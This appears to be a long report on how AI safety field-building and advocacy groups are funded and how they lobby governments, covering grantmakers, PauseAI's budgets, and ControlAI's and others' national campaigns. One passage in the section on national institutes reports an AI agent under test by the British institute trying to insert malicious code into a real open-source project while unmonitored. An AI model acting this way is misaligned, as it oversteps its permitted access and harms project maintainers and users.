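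Field-building grants come from its capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and now has 11 staff. That is nearly $14 million per person, which leaves little time for small requests. Other organisations handle some of these, such as Kairos for university groups.

Coefficient also wants more people to start large projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The scheme covers technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it. An organiser planning a regional training centre might qualify, but someone who wants to run evening courses in one country probably needs a different funder.

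A commenter on a post by a Coefficient grantmaker suggested insuring people who fear that founding a field-building organisation would damage their careers. Anyone who tried, failed and could not find a decent job would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. This would cost at most $300,000 per person, though the commenter expected most people to find work within months.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It asks outside experts, called recommenders, to assess applications through the S-process. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar to an organisation would be and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Software turns these estimates into a proposed division of the money, which the recommenders can discuss and revise.

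Suppose, in a simplified case, that one recommender has $300,000 to divide between a national group and a research institute. She values the group's first dollar at 10 points, falling steadily to zero at $200,000. She values the institute's first dollar at 6 points, falling to zero at $600,000. If the group has received x thousand dollars and the institute y thousand, the next dollar is worth

10 − 0.05x to the group and 6 − 0.01y to the institute.

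The group gets the first $80,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 6 points. The software divides the rest so that the last dollar is worth the same in both places:

10 − 0.05x = 6 − 0.01y, with x + y = 300.

The group ends up with about $117,000 and the institute with about $183,000. A small organisation can do well under this system if recommenders understand what its first $50,000 would buy, so it should explain this near the top of its application.

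Recommenders may not read an application closely. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi (2025) writes that he spent far more than the required hours on SFF applications but still could not seriously investigate all the promising ones, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. In 2021 he had struggled to find applicants worth funding, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. He advises small donors not to spend too long on research, and large donors to do their own.

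The S-process is also slow. SFF's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with results planned for between September and November. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, uses the same method but is meant to take less of everyone's time and to run four rounds a year. Tallinn, Moskovitz and others provided its initial funding. Its first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations due on 23 October. Zvi (2026) had no time to update his long list of charities that year, and *Giving Tuesday* concentrated on Lightcone Commons instead.

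The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Marius Hobbhahn used one to start AI safety research alongside his doctorate in 2022, and later founded Apollo Research. He says personal grants removed his excuse for not trying, and that he was encouraged by someone else's willingness to bet on him. The fund was in transition in summer 2026, and applicants risked delays.

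*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, by a member of LTFF's team, describes the fund's role. The fund supports people changing careers, researchers outside the big laboratories, and some unusual projects. It gives the field a source of money that is independent of AI companies. The fund estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten years of one person's work.

Manifund can decide within days. It gives budgets to "regrantors", individuals who can each approve a grant without asking a committee, so an organiser may need to persuade only one person. Everything on the site is public, which is a disadvantage when an appeal falls short, as the ILINA Program's did.

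BlueDot Impact began making fast grants to new projects and individuals in 2026. It had given $400,000 when it announced plans to increase that tenfold, which is the basis for the table's $4 million estimate. BlueDot now puts its total at $12.6 million, so the estimate was probably too low. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager runs with money from several donors, looks for urgent gaps that slower funders would miss.

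### Members and small donors

Income from the public is the main alternative to grants, and campaigns are better placed to raise it than training programmes. PauseAI France, for example, has more than 100 paying members and employs its own staff. PauseAI describes it as its first self-supporting chapter.

Elsewhere the sums are small. PauseAI US asked the public for $10,000 to buy two years of software for tracking supporters' calls to politicians, and its fundraising page showed $6,375 from nine people. A single rich supporter can make more difference than many ordinary ones. For example, one individual has given $90,000 to PauseAI US.

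Some help comes as goods or services. Google has given PauseAI a grant worth $10,000 a month in advertising, although PauseAI wants to stop Google's most advanced AI research. PauseAI cannot spend the grant on salaries.

Campaigns can also approach funders outside AI safety. The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive but non-violent climate activism, said in August 2026 that more than a third of its support that year had gone to groups planning campaigns on data centres and AI. It sometimes supports groups before they have a name. According to *Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement*, an opinion piece written on the fund's behalf and published by Common Dreams, 833 groups in 49 American states were opposing data centres with almost no institutional money. Most of these groups are worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, so a campaign about losing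 control of AI would have to decide how much of its message to change.

### How much reaches national groups and campaigns

There seems to be no published total for AI safety grants outside the United States and Britain. The known grants are small. Condor Camp's two grants from Coefficient come to about $950,000, whereas Kairos has raised $50 million, some of which will reach student groups abroad.

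Other funding helps people from these countries but is spent elsewhere. When a Brazilian researcher takes up a MATS fellowship in Berkeley, the grant supports them, but part of it pays for rent in California. An accurate total would have to separate such fellowships from grants to organisations in Brazil, which can use the money to train the next group of students.

China's legal limits on donors keep its independent groups short of money. The funding gap between them and American groups may widen, since ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* predicts that American philanthropy will grow quickly.

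Grassroots campaigns are easier to compare with the rest of the field, because PauseAI Global has published its spending. Da Rui and Fournes (2026), in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, report that the organisation had used less than $600,000 since 2023. Maxime Fournes is its chief executive, and the post is a request for donations. Dividing by three years and comparing the result with Coefficient's estimated total for 2025 gives

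$600,000 / 3 = $200,000 a year

$200,000 / $400,000,000 = 0.0005 = 0.05%.

PauseAI Global's annual spending was at most 0.05% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. It had chapters or groups in more than 15 countries, so its spending averaged about $13,000 per country.

This comparison exaggerates the gap between campaigning and research, because it covers only one campaign. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own donors, including SFF and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Other advocacy groups have far more money. The $400 million also pays for many kinds of work besides research, including policy and training. But even if all grassroots campaigns together had spent ten times PauseAI Global's budget, that would be only 0.5% of what Coefficient gave.

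PauseAI Global did so much on so little money by relying on volunteers. McAleese counted 20 full-time staff at PauseAI. If that is right, $200,000 a year would have paid them an average of $10,000 each, before any spending on events or travel. Fournes worked full time without pay for two years. An organisation can start this way, but it will tend to lose organisers who have rent to pay and no savings.

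### When the money runs out

Da Rui and Fournes published their appeal about four months before PauseAI Global's money was due to run out in October 2026. They gave donors three budgets:

| Yearly budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The current executive team and two training conferences a year |
| About $1M | More staff, including two regional organisers and directors for operations, policy and fundraising; money for new chapters, especially in Asia |
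| About $3.5M | Five regional organisers, senior staff to lobby in places such as Britain and the EU, paid advertising, and about ten times as much for chapters |

The middle budget is 0.1% of what Coefficient was expected to give in 2026. In an older roadmap, PauseAI asked for €200,000, €600,000 or more than €1.2 million. At the time, it had about €90,000 in the bank and nearly everyone worked for free. The minimum has risen partly because PauseAI Global now has a paid team, which can do more than volunteers but cannot wait as long for the next grant.

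Runway is easy to calculate:

months of runway = money in the bank / net spending per month.

At $300,000 a year, PauseAI Global would spend $25,000 a month, so four months of runway would be about $100,000. SFF's deadlines had passed or were about to, and Lightcone Commons would not announce its first recommendations until late October.

One reader asked how PauseAI Global was telling volunteers about its funding shortfall, since local organisers relied on central staff who might be gone within months. The organisation seems to have announced neither that it is closing nor that it has raised the money. Astral Codex Ten was still recommending it to readers outside the United States in September, before the deadline.

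PauseAI Global paid all of PauseAI UK's costs until chapters became separate organisations responsible for their own fundraising. After that, it could support the British chapter only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI UK needed at least £100,000 a year, but as the deadline approached, it had raised about £5,000 from individuals, enough for 18 days.

Money was still short on 25 November, when Vael Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, appealed for funding that would arrive within weeks rather than months. Gates, who had worked full time in grassroots advocacy and founded the campaign Humans in Control, thinks there is little time left to slow AI development. Gates called grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given how urgent it is and what it could achieve. The post consists mostly of the organisations' descriptions of themselves,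 which Gates says nobody independently verified.

Gates also argues that organisations short of money develop a "scarcity mindset" and stop trying ambitious things. This is plausible, because an organiser with two months' salary in the bank cannot responsibly book a hall for next spring. Lack of money also makes poor results harder to interpret, since a funder may turn down a campaign for achieving little when it achieved little because it had no money.

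### Why campaigns receive so little

Many people who fund research doubt that campaigns work. They think public opinion has little influence on how governments treat advanced AI, or that a movement couldn't grow fast enough to matter. Da Rui and Fournes respond by citing Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but told them she needed more public support. This is only one politician's account, and it doesn't show that letters and marches would change her vote.

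A movement could also lose its focus as it grows. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction risk than about other complaints they have with AI. His chapter tries to keep its message to politicians focused on extinction risk. Companies or politicians could also take over a large movement and use its support to pass laws that protect the biggest AI firms.

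These doubts are a good reason to be careful with a $3.5 million request, but a weaker reason to refuse $300,000, which would let a funder learn more for less than 0.1% of Coefficient's 2025 spending. But a campaign can do more damage than a failed research project, so the loss could exceed the amount of the grant.

American law accounts for part of the gap. Charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can take tax-deductible gifts, but they can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. Organisations under section 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, and their donors can remain anonymous. Super PACs (political action committees) can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising but must name their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* explains how donors can avoid being named by giving to a 501(c)(4) that passes the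 money to a super PAC.

Astral Codex Ten notes that some political groups cannot take certain kinds of institutional money and so need small donors. But charities can legally teach people about AI risk, train volunteers and hold a peaceful march. Gates says grassroots organisations of both tax types are badly underfunded, which suggests that legal limits are not the main cause of the underfunding.

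The law can still make fundraising harder for a group abroad. One American considering supporting PauseAI had most of his donation money in a donor-advised fund, an account that pays out to charities. He looked at PauseAI US because it is an American charity, while PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation. A foreign group can reach such donors through an American fiscal sponsor, as ILINA does.

Donors also worry about their reputations. In April 2026 someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the suspect had posted in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI forbids violence and refuses to work with people who advocate it, but it cannot control everyone who joins its open chat. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a broad movement that could turn their anger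 into political action. If so, leaving peaceful campaigns without organisers could make violence more likely.

Another reputational problem is that a national group that takes a well-known campaign's name will also attract some of its opponents. In the comments on Da Rui and Fournes' appeal, one reader refused to support either PauseAI organisation. He objected to personal attacks on him and others by Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, and thought PauseAI Global had not been fully open about how closely the two were once linked. Staff at PauseAI US defended telling people that it is wrong to work for AI companies. Another reader liked much of what Elmore had written and was considering a donation.

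Elmore's explanation is that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave her the runaround because it wanted the AI company Anthropic to win. She offered no evidence of its motives, but Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz also invested. A pause could reduce the value of such investments.

Tallinn's giving shows that these ties do not determine what a funder supports. He wants speed limits on AI development, off-switches and laws that make companies pay for harm, and his fund has supported PauseAI US. Friendships and shared opinions may influence grantmakers more than owning stock does. People who believe a careful company should stay at the forefront of AI development will see less value in a campaign to stop that development, whether or not they own part of the company. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because much of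 its wealth depends on the success of a company that PauseAI wants to restrain.

Doubts about effectiveness and fear of embarrassment probably explain most of the gap, because they would put off even a donor with no links to AI companies. Outsiders cannot tell how much donors' financial ties to those companies add. A campaign that depends on a few funders with similar friends and investments has good reason to look for other kinds of funders.

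### Money from AI company employees

Many more donors may soon appear. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht predicted in July 2026 that employees of leading AI companies would become very rich within months as their employers went public. Many of these employees worry about AI and think the American government is handling it badly. Leicht warns that the United States has too few political organisations that can use the money well.

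Leicht believes the existing organisations have all made much the same bet. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, proposed a federal law based on the strictest state rules for advanced AI. In return, it would have overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who admits he liked the proposal, thinks its opponents made a reasonable choice but that other politicians will now be afraid to suggest compromises.

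If new donors have only these groups to choose from, they could give more than the groups can use and provoke a backlash, or give nothing. Leicht wants people to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives.

Some employees of AI companies have already given. By April 2026, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren of Anthropic were among six people who had given directly to super PACs linked to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Anthropic itself gave Public First Action $20 million, on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of what the group passed to its super PACs must have come from other, anonymous donors. In July, Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, a Swedish summary of a *Wired* report, said that seven OpenAI employees had given to Guardrails Alliance, another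 PAC that supports regulation. The largest gift was $200,000, and PauseAI Global's spending averages no more than that a year.

Most of this money has gone to American politics and doesn't help a group in Warsaw or Nairobi. But an employee from Poland or Kenya might be willing to fund a group at home, and can decide without a committee. The organisers should be open about such a gift, because a ministry that later learns that employees of an American AI company paid for a group's policy advice may wonder whose interests the advice serves.

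Some donors are already planning around the expected wealth. The reader who was considering PauseAI US wanted to fund causes that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money". Campaigns that criticise AI companies may benefit from such donors, although nobody knows how many of these donors exist.

### A first-year budget

The budget below is for a hypothetical national group with two full-time staff in a European country with moderate costs. The director's salary is near the bottom of the €45,000 to €78,000 range that ENAIS advertised for the Netherlands. Pay, taxes and rents differ widely, and a group in Nepal or Kenya could probably do the same work for much less.

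| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Director | €50,000 |
| Programme organiser | €40,000 |
| Employer's taxes and contributions, at 20% | €18,000 |
| Rooms and desks in a shared office | €5,000 |
| Courses and public events | €9,000 |
| Travel, including one visit to a hub | €5,000 |
| Accounting, legal advice and insurance | €5,000 |
| Website and software | €2,000 |
| Reserve, at 10% of the above | €13,400 |
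| **Total** | **€147,400** |

Staff account for 73% of the total, so a group short of money cannot solve the problem by cutting food at events. A fiscal sponsor that charged 5% would add about €7,400. For comparison, a small non-profit that runs an online directory of AI safety resources employs one full-time and one part-time person on about $100,000 a year from SFF.

The organisers should also prepare a version for €40,000. That could pay for a half-time director for a year (€30,000 with taxes), one or two courses and some public events (€5,000), and basic administration and travel (€5,000). LTFF, Manifund or BlueDot could plausibly make a grant of that size. The smaller version would also help an SFF recommender see what the first €40,000 would achieve.

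If the group receives the full €147,400 in January and leaves the reserve alone, it will spend about €11,200 a month. At the end of June it will have €80,400, enough for just over seven months. At the end of September it will have enough for four months, which is less time than some funders take to decide. The director should therefore apply for second-year funding by early summer, when the group may have finished only one course and have few results to report.

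## Advising and lobbying a national government

Some national groups spend their money mainly on trying to change government policy rather than on training newcomers. They usually have a few professional staff and work in countries where none of the companies building the most capable AI systems are based, so even a minister who agrees with them can't order an American or Chinese company to stop. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London.

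### Ways to reach officials and legislators

A written submission takes little more than staff time. Governments and parliamentary committees regularly ask for comments on bills and strategies, and anyone can respond. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a non-profit, has sent the federal government recommendations since 2022, including comments on a proposed AI law.

Submissions can lead to an invitation to testify. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) records a January hearing at which AIGS Canada's founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, had five minutes to present four requests. Members then questioned him in rounds of five or six minutes. One asked what evidence justified urgent federal action, and suggested that Canada might first have to deal with deepfakes and with chatbots that had encouraged people to kill themselves. A group worried about losing control of AI can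 expect this question. Tessari L'Allié replied that he supported action on present harms, but that those harms mattered most as early signs of what more capable systems could do.

Briefings reach legislators who would not read a written submission. ControlAI is a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In December 2024 it began asking British politicians for meetings, although it had no contacts in parliament. Its staff explain the risk of extinction and ask each politician to sign a short statement in favour of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. They later ask supportive politicians to speak publicly and act in parliament.

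About half of the previously uncommitted politicians ControlAI meets agree to sign, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* The post's two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. The figure probably overstates how persuasive the briefings are, because politicians who agree to a meeting are more likely to be sympathetic already.

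Letters signed by experts whom officials have heard of give a small organisation more authority. Famous people sign more readily if the text commits them to little. For example, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, asks governments to agree on things AI must never do. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, it suggests several possible limits, such as a ban on designing biological weapons, but does not specify which to adopt.

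A model bill is more precise. ControlAI wrote one with the help of parliamentary lawyers and says in its *Campaign Statement* that it presented a full draft to the Prime Minister's office. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban any AI system able to cause serious damage to British security by making the authorities ineffective. It would also let the government restrict "precursors", resources that could help someone build such a system.

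Sobel's is a private member's bill, which an individual legislator introduces without government backing, and such bills rarely become law. An amendment to a bill the government already wants to pass has a better chance. Sobel had tried this in March 2026, when he and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill (full text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Under the amendment, ministers could have received the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would have had to explain any such order to Parliament within seven days. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence. The government has since rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon,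 While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

International summits give governments a reason to promise something by a fixed date. Campaigners can then quote the promise at home, as Australian groups were able to do after the Seoul summit in May 2024. But a summit can end in a declaration that changes nothing. More than 80 countries sent delegations to New Delhi in early 2026, and the French AI safety centre CeSIA summed up the result in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

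### Four organisations and their governments

| Organisation | Founder or leader | Staff | Main requests | Government action by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors, with Australians for AI Safety | Greg Sadler, chief executive | – | A national AI safety institute | Announced the institute in November 2025; now running |
| AIGS Canada | Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder | – | A central AI agency, safety funding, international cooperation, a national conversation | Created a safety institute and appointed an AI minister, but passed no AI law |
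| CeSIA, France | Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, co-founder | 7 | International red lines | No binding agreement |
| ControlAI, Britain | Andrea Miotti, founder | Under 15, about 3 of them briefing British politicians | Binding regulation, then a ban on superintelligence | Declined to back a ban; plans to seek a G20 agreement |

Tessari L'Allié of AIGS Canada made the requests in the table to a parliamentary committee in January 2024. When an MP later asked him what had come of them, he answered that Canada had taken "baby steps", such as creating its safety institute, and that most of the work remained (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*). He did not say that AIGS Canada had caused any of these steps. The AI law he had testified about, part of Bill C-27, never passed.

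His requests have also changed. AIGS Canada's latest white paper, from October 2025, asks the government to treat AI as a crisis on the scale of Covid, lead global talks, prepare the country for disruption and hold public hearings nationwide. But at the later hearing he said that safety was moving too fast for public consultation, and that the government should act first and explain afterwards, though he still wanted the public to have a say on jobs. The change is understandable if he thinks time is short, but a group that calls for a national conversation about AI will find it awkward to leave out safety, the most important subject.

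ControlAI (2026) reports that its work "led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence" in the Canadian Parliament. If this includes the ethics committee's study of AI, ControlAI had little time to bring it about. The committee adopted the motion for the study on 17 September 2025, only about a month after ControlAI's sole staff member for Canada seems to have started briefing politicians there. ControlAI may have encouraged the study or helped to find witnesses. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who says he helped to found ControlAI, have both testified before a Canadian committee. But AIGS Canada had been talking to Parliament for three years, and the official record doesn't show who persuaded the members.

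CeSIA, which grew out of the student organisation EffiSciences, started in France when the country's leaders distrusted regulation of powerful AI models. In 2024 the government's AI commission described an American rule requiring reports when foreigners train such models as a way to slow other countries down and reinforce American domination, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). President Emmanuel Macron wanted Europe to be independent of both Washington and Beijing. A French group that only repeated American safety arguments would have been at a disadvantage.

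CeSIA's best-known project was an international campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which it organised with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Segerie (2026) calls himself its initiator. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the United Nations with about 200 signatories. The campaign's *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* now lists more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations.

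The researcher Yoshua Bengio then mentioned the call at the UN Security Council. Segerie writes that almost all the council's members favoured AI regulation or red lines, but a government can favour regulation without accepting any absolute limit. The call's deadline for an agreement is the end of 2026, and governments are going to miss it. The French government does not seem to have adopted the proposal either. With seven people, CeSIA has put its idea in front of diplomats, but it has not yet changed what any government does.

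ControlAI's progress is easier to measure. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories, or about 94 a year. lgonza compares this with Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that gained about 45 a year, and concludes that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest in recent British history. But the total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the rest sit in the unelected House of Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons:

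46 MPs / (16 months / 12) ≈ 35 MPs a year.

On that measure, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, was more than twice as fast, with 87 MPs in about a year. But it had well-connected leaders and a cause that many MPs already supported, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for three people without contacts.

Recruitment also seems to have slowed. ControlAI passed 100 signatories in December 2025, after a year of work, and added about 25 in the next five months. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125". ControlAI may have reached the most sympathetic politicians first. It had also begun to spend more of its meetings on the case for a ban, as *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (ControlAI, 2026) explains.

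The statement was fairly easy for Labour politicians to sign, because they were asking the government to keep a promise. Labour's election manifesto had already pledged binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out. ControlAI began its briefings after the election, so it cannot take credit for the pledge. The government has not yet fulfilled the pledge.

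The parliamentary record shows ControlAI's ideas spreading. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Leahy asked Canada for similar measures.

Ministers were less receptive. When ControlAI passed 100 signatories, the technology department replied that existing rules covered AI, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In September 2026 the government declined to support Sobel's bill, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

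The AI industry had far better access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The comparison isn't quite fair because ControlAI mostly targeted backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills the government supports.

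The government's position then changed quickly. On 30 November 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of it. He promised a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his warning to conversations with the UK AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Burnham also cited a recent cyberattack on the welfare department, in which he said the attackers had used AI.

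Those events and the institute's advice probably mattered more than ControlAI's briefings. The briefings may still have made it easier for Burnham to speak this way, because dozens of MPs had already signed a stronger statement. But he has not banned superintelligence, and the compact does not exist yet.

### Who can take credit for an institute

New AI safety institutes are a useful test of advocacy because the decision to create one is public and dated. Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) presented the decision as a response to calls from the country's AI safety community since 2023. Sadler, the campaign's spokesperson and the head of Good Ancestors, called an institute one of the main measures experts had asked for.

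In Ayres (2025), *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, the industry minister and his deputy say they funded the institute to deliver the commitment Australia had made in Seoul, and neither mentions a campaign. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering could also claim some credit, since it had recommended an institute the week before, according to its *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025).

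InnovationAus' *Australia to Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that by November 2025 Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul declaration without an institute. AI safety experts had publicly complained about this earlier in the year. The other signatories are only a rough comparison, but if they all had institutes, Australia would probably have created one eventually even without Sadler and his allies. They may have made it happen sooner, or stopped ministers from quietly dropping the promise. A funder could reasonably credit them with bringing the institute forward by some months, but not with its existence.

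They may have had more influence on what the institute does. They warned on the day of the announcement that its leadership and focus would be critical. Its early job advertisements listed loss of control among the risks it would study, according to the Australian commentator behind hey.paris. The department also held information sessions for non-profits and other groups in April 2026. But the British institute had already set a similar agenda, and Australia may simply have copied it.

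Germany's decision to create an AI security institute is weaker evidence that advocacy works. Its National Security Council made the decision in June 2026, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, to attack German banks and other financial firms had drawn wider attention to the subject. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) does not credit any campaign group. ControlAI had one employee briefing German politicians, and PauseAI Germany was also contacting them, but fear of the new model and the example of a dozen other countries seem enough to explain the decision.

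The government has not settled what the institute will do, so outside groups can still influence the decision. Bitkom, which represents digital companies, wants it to study threats from the most advanced models and stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and AI at work as well. An AI safety group might agree with Bitkom about what the institute should study but disagree that it should stay out of regulation.

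### What a country can do about AI built elsewhere

A government can set conditions for selling an AI product to its citizens, wherever the developer is based. Tessari L'Allié told the ethics committee that Canada can't stop a teenager in Russia from making a deepfake, but it can require Google to take deepfakes down if it wants to operate in Canada. Australia applies its existing consumer, medical and workplace laws to AI. Such rules work well for harms caused by a product's use, but they do much less about a dangerous model that escapes from a laboratory in California, since the developer may never have offered it for sale.

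A country's influence over companies also depends on the size of its market. A Canadian MP noted that companies have threatened to leave Europe if its rules become too strict. They would lose a great deal by leaving the European Union, but could more easily withhold a product from Australia or Norway. Smaller countries therefore have more influence if they adopt the same rules.

A national AI safety institute can test foreign models, so its government doesn't have to take the companies' word for what the models can do. In *AI Safety Forum*, Australia's assistant technology minister, Charlton, says the country's institute was testing advanced models with technical partners in its first month. In May 2026 it signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise. A small institute can also specialise, and hey.paris suggests checking how models handle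 Indigenous names, regional accents and local regulations, which an American company might neglect.

The commentator also doubts how much Australia's A$29.9 million can achieve if its institute sees models only after release. Testers often need a company's permission to examine a model, and even the British institute cannot order a company to delay a release. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority must act on a serious finding. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 an AI agent that the British institute was testing tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. Staff had given it internet access and were not actively monitoring it.

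A country with no leading AI company can present itself as a more neutral host for diplomatic talks. Tessari L'Allié wants Canada to do the preparatory work for a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis leaves them no alternative. Burnham has a nearer opportunity, because Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. He wants developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their safety measures, and he has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries.

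**Coalitions.** David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Canadian industry committee that Canada's role was to assemble a coalition of middle powers. He thought that together they might be large enough for the United States and China to give them a say. ControlAI imagines a similar coalition enforcing a ban on superintelligence through inspections and sanctions, as countries have done with nuclear weapons.

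Advocates in these countries often ask for investment in domestic AI as well. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign there, told Ahmed that she would count serious spending on British AI as a success, along with formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. More domestic computing power would make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it could also add another competitor to the race, as the Brazilian organiser feared.

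### Why Washington, Beijing and the companies may matter more

Duvenaud made the sceptics' main point in his testimony to the committee. According to the openparliament.ca transcript, he said that practically every company with a serious chance of building AI that matches people at most tasks was in the United States, so the decision lay there, and that the Americans did not seem very interested in acting. President Donald Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). China has its own developers, and Canadian politicians cannot vote on what companies in either country build.

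Dependence on American technology makes this worse. Tessari L'Allié said that Canada buys most of its computing power from the United States, which could cut it off. The chair of a British parliamentary committee reminded MPs in June that the American government had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A coalition that threatened to restrict American products would have to consider what the United States could withhold in return. If an AI system escaped human control abroad, a switch in a British data centre would turn off only what was running in that data centre.

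The advocates' strongest reply is that the great powers are vulnerable too. Tessari L'Allié argues that neither the United States nor China could defend itself against an AI system that outsmarted everyone, so both will eventually need an agreement. A smaller country can draft that agreement before they want it. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a crisis serious enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but mild enough to leave time for negotiations.

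AI safety institutes give a more practical reason for optimism. Britain's has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, AP reports, and other countries have used it as a model. If American officials later want to regulate AI, they may need tests and standards that the British have already developed, and companies would have less reason to dismiss these as untried.

A national group can also ask its government for measures that don't need US approval. Canada can protect its power grid against AI-assisted attacks, and Australia can decide whether to let an untested system handle welfare claims. These measures would be worth having even if no treaty follows. ControlAI exists to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which these measures would not do, so their value depends on what a donor wants to prevent.

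The timing is harder to defend. Burnham hopes the G20 will sign his compact in November 2027, almost a year after Rodriguez warned that people outside the AI companies could lose their influence within 12 to 18 months.

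## Organising volunteers and protests across countries

PauseAI organises voters who want companies to stop developing the most capable AI systems. It aims to give politicians a reason to act, which they may lack even after a briefing has convinced them that advanced AI is dangerous. It is the best-documented AI safety campaign that works in many countries with few paid staff, though most of the documentation comes from PauseAI itself.

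### From one organiser to a federation

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to PauseAI, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger. He recruited the first members through Discord, a chat platform, and held weekly group calls. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, as Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) also reports. People in other countries began handing out flyers or contacting politicians, and some of their groups grew into national chapters.

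PauseAI often protests around international summits. It demonstrated at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in 13 countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024. For the Paris summit in February 2025, it added protests in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The early crowds were small. About 20 people, mostly young men, came to the London protest in May 2024 and were still learning their chants, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*

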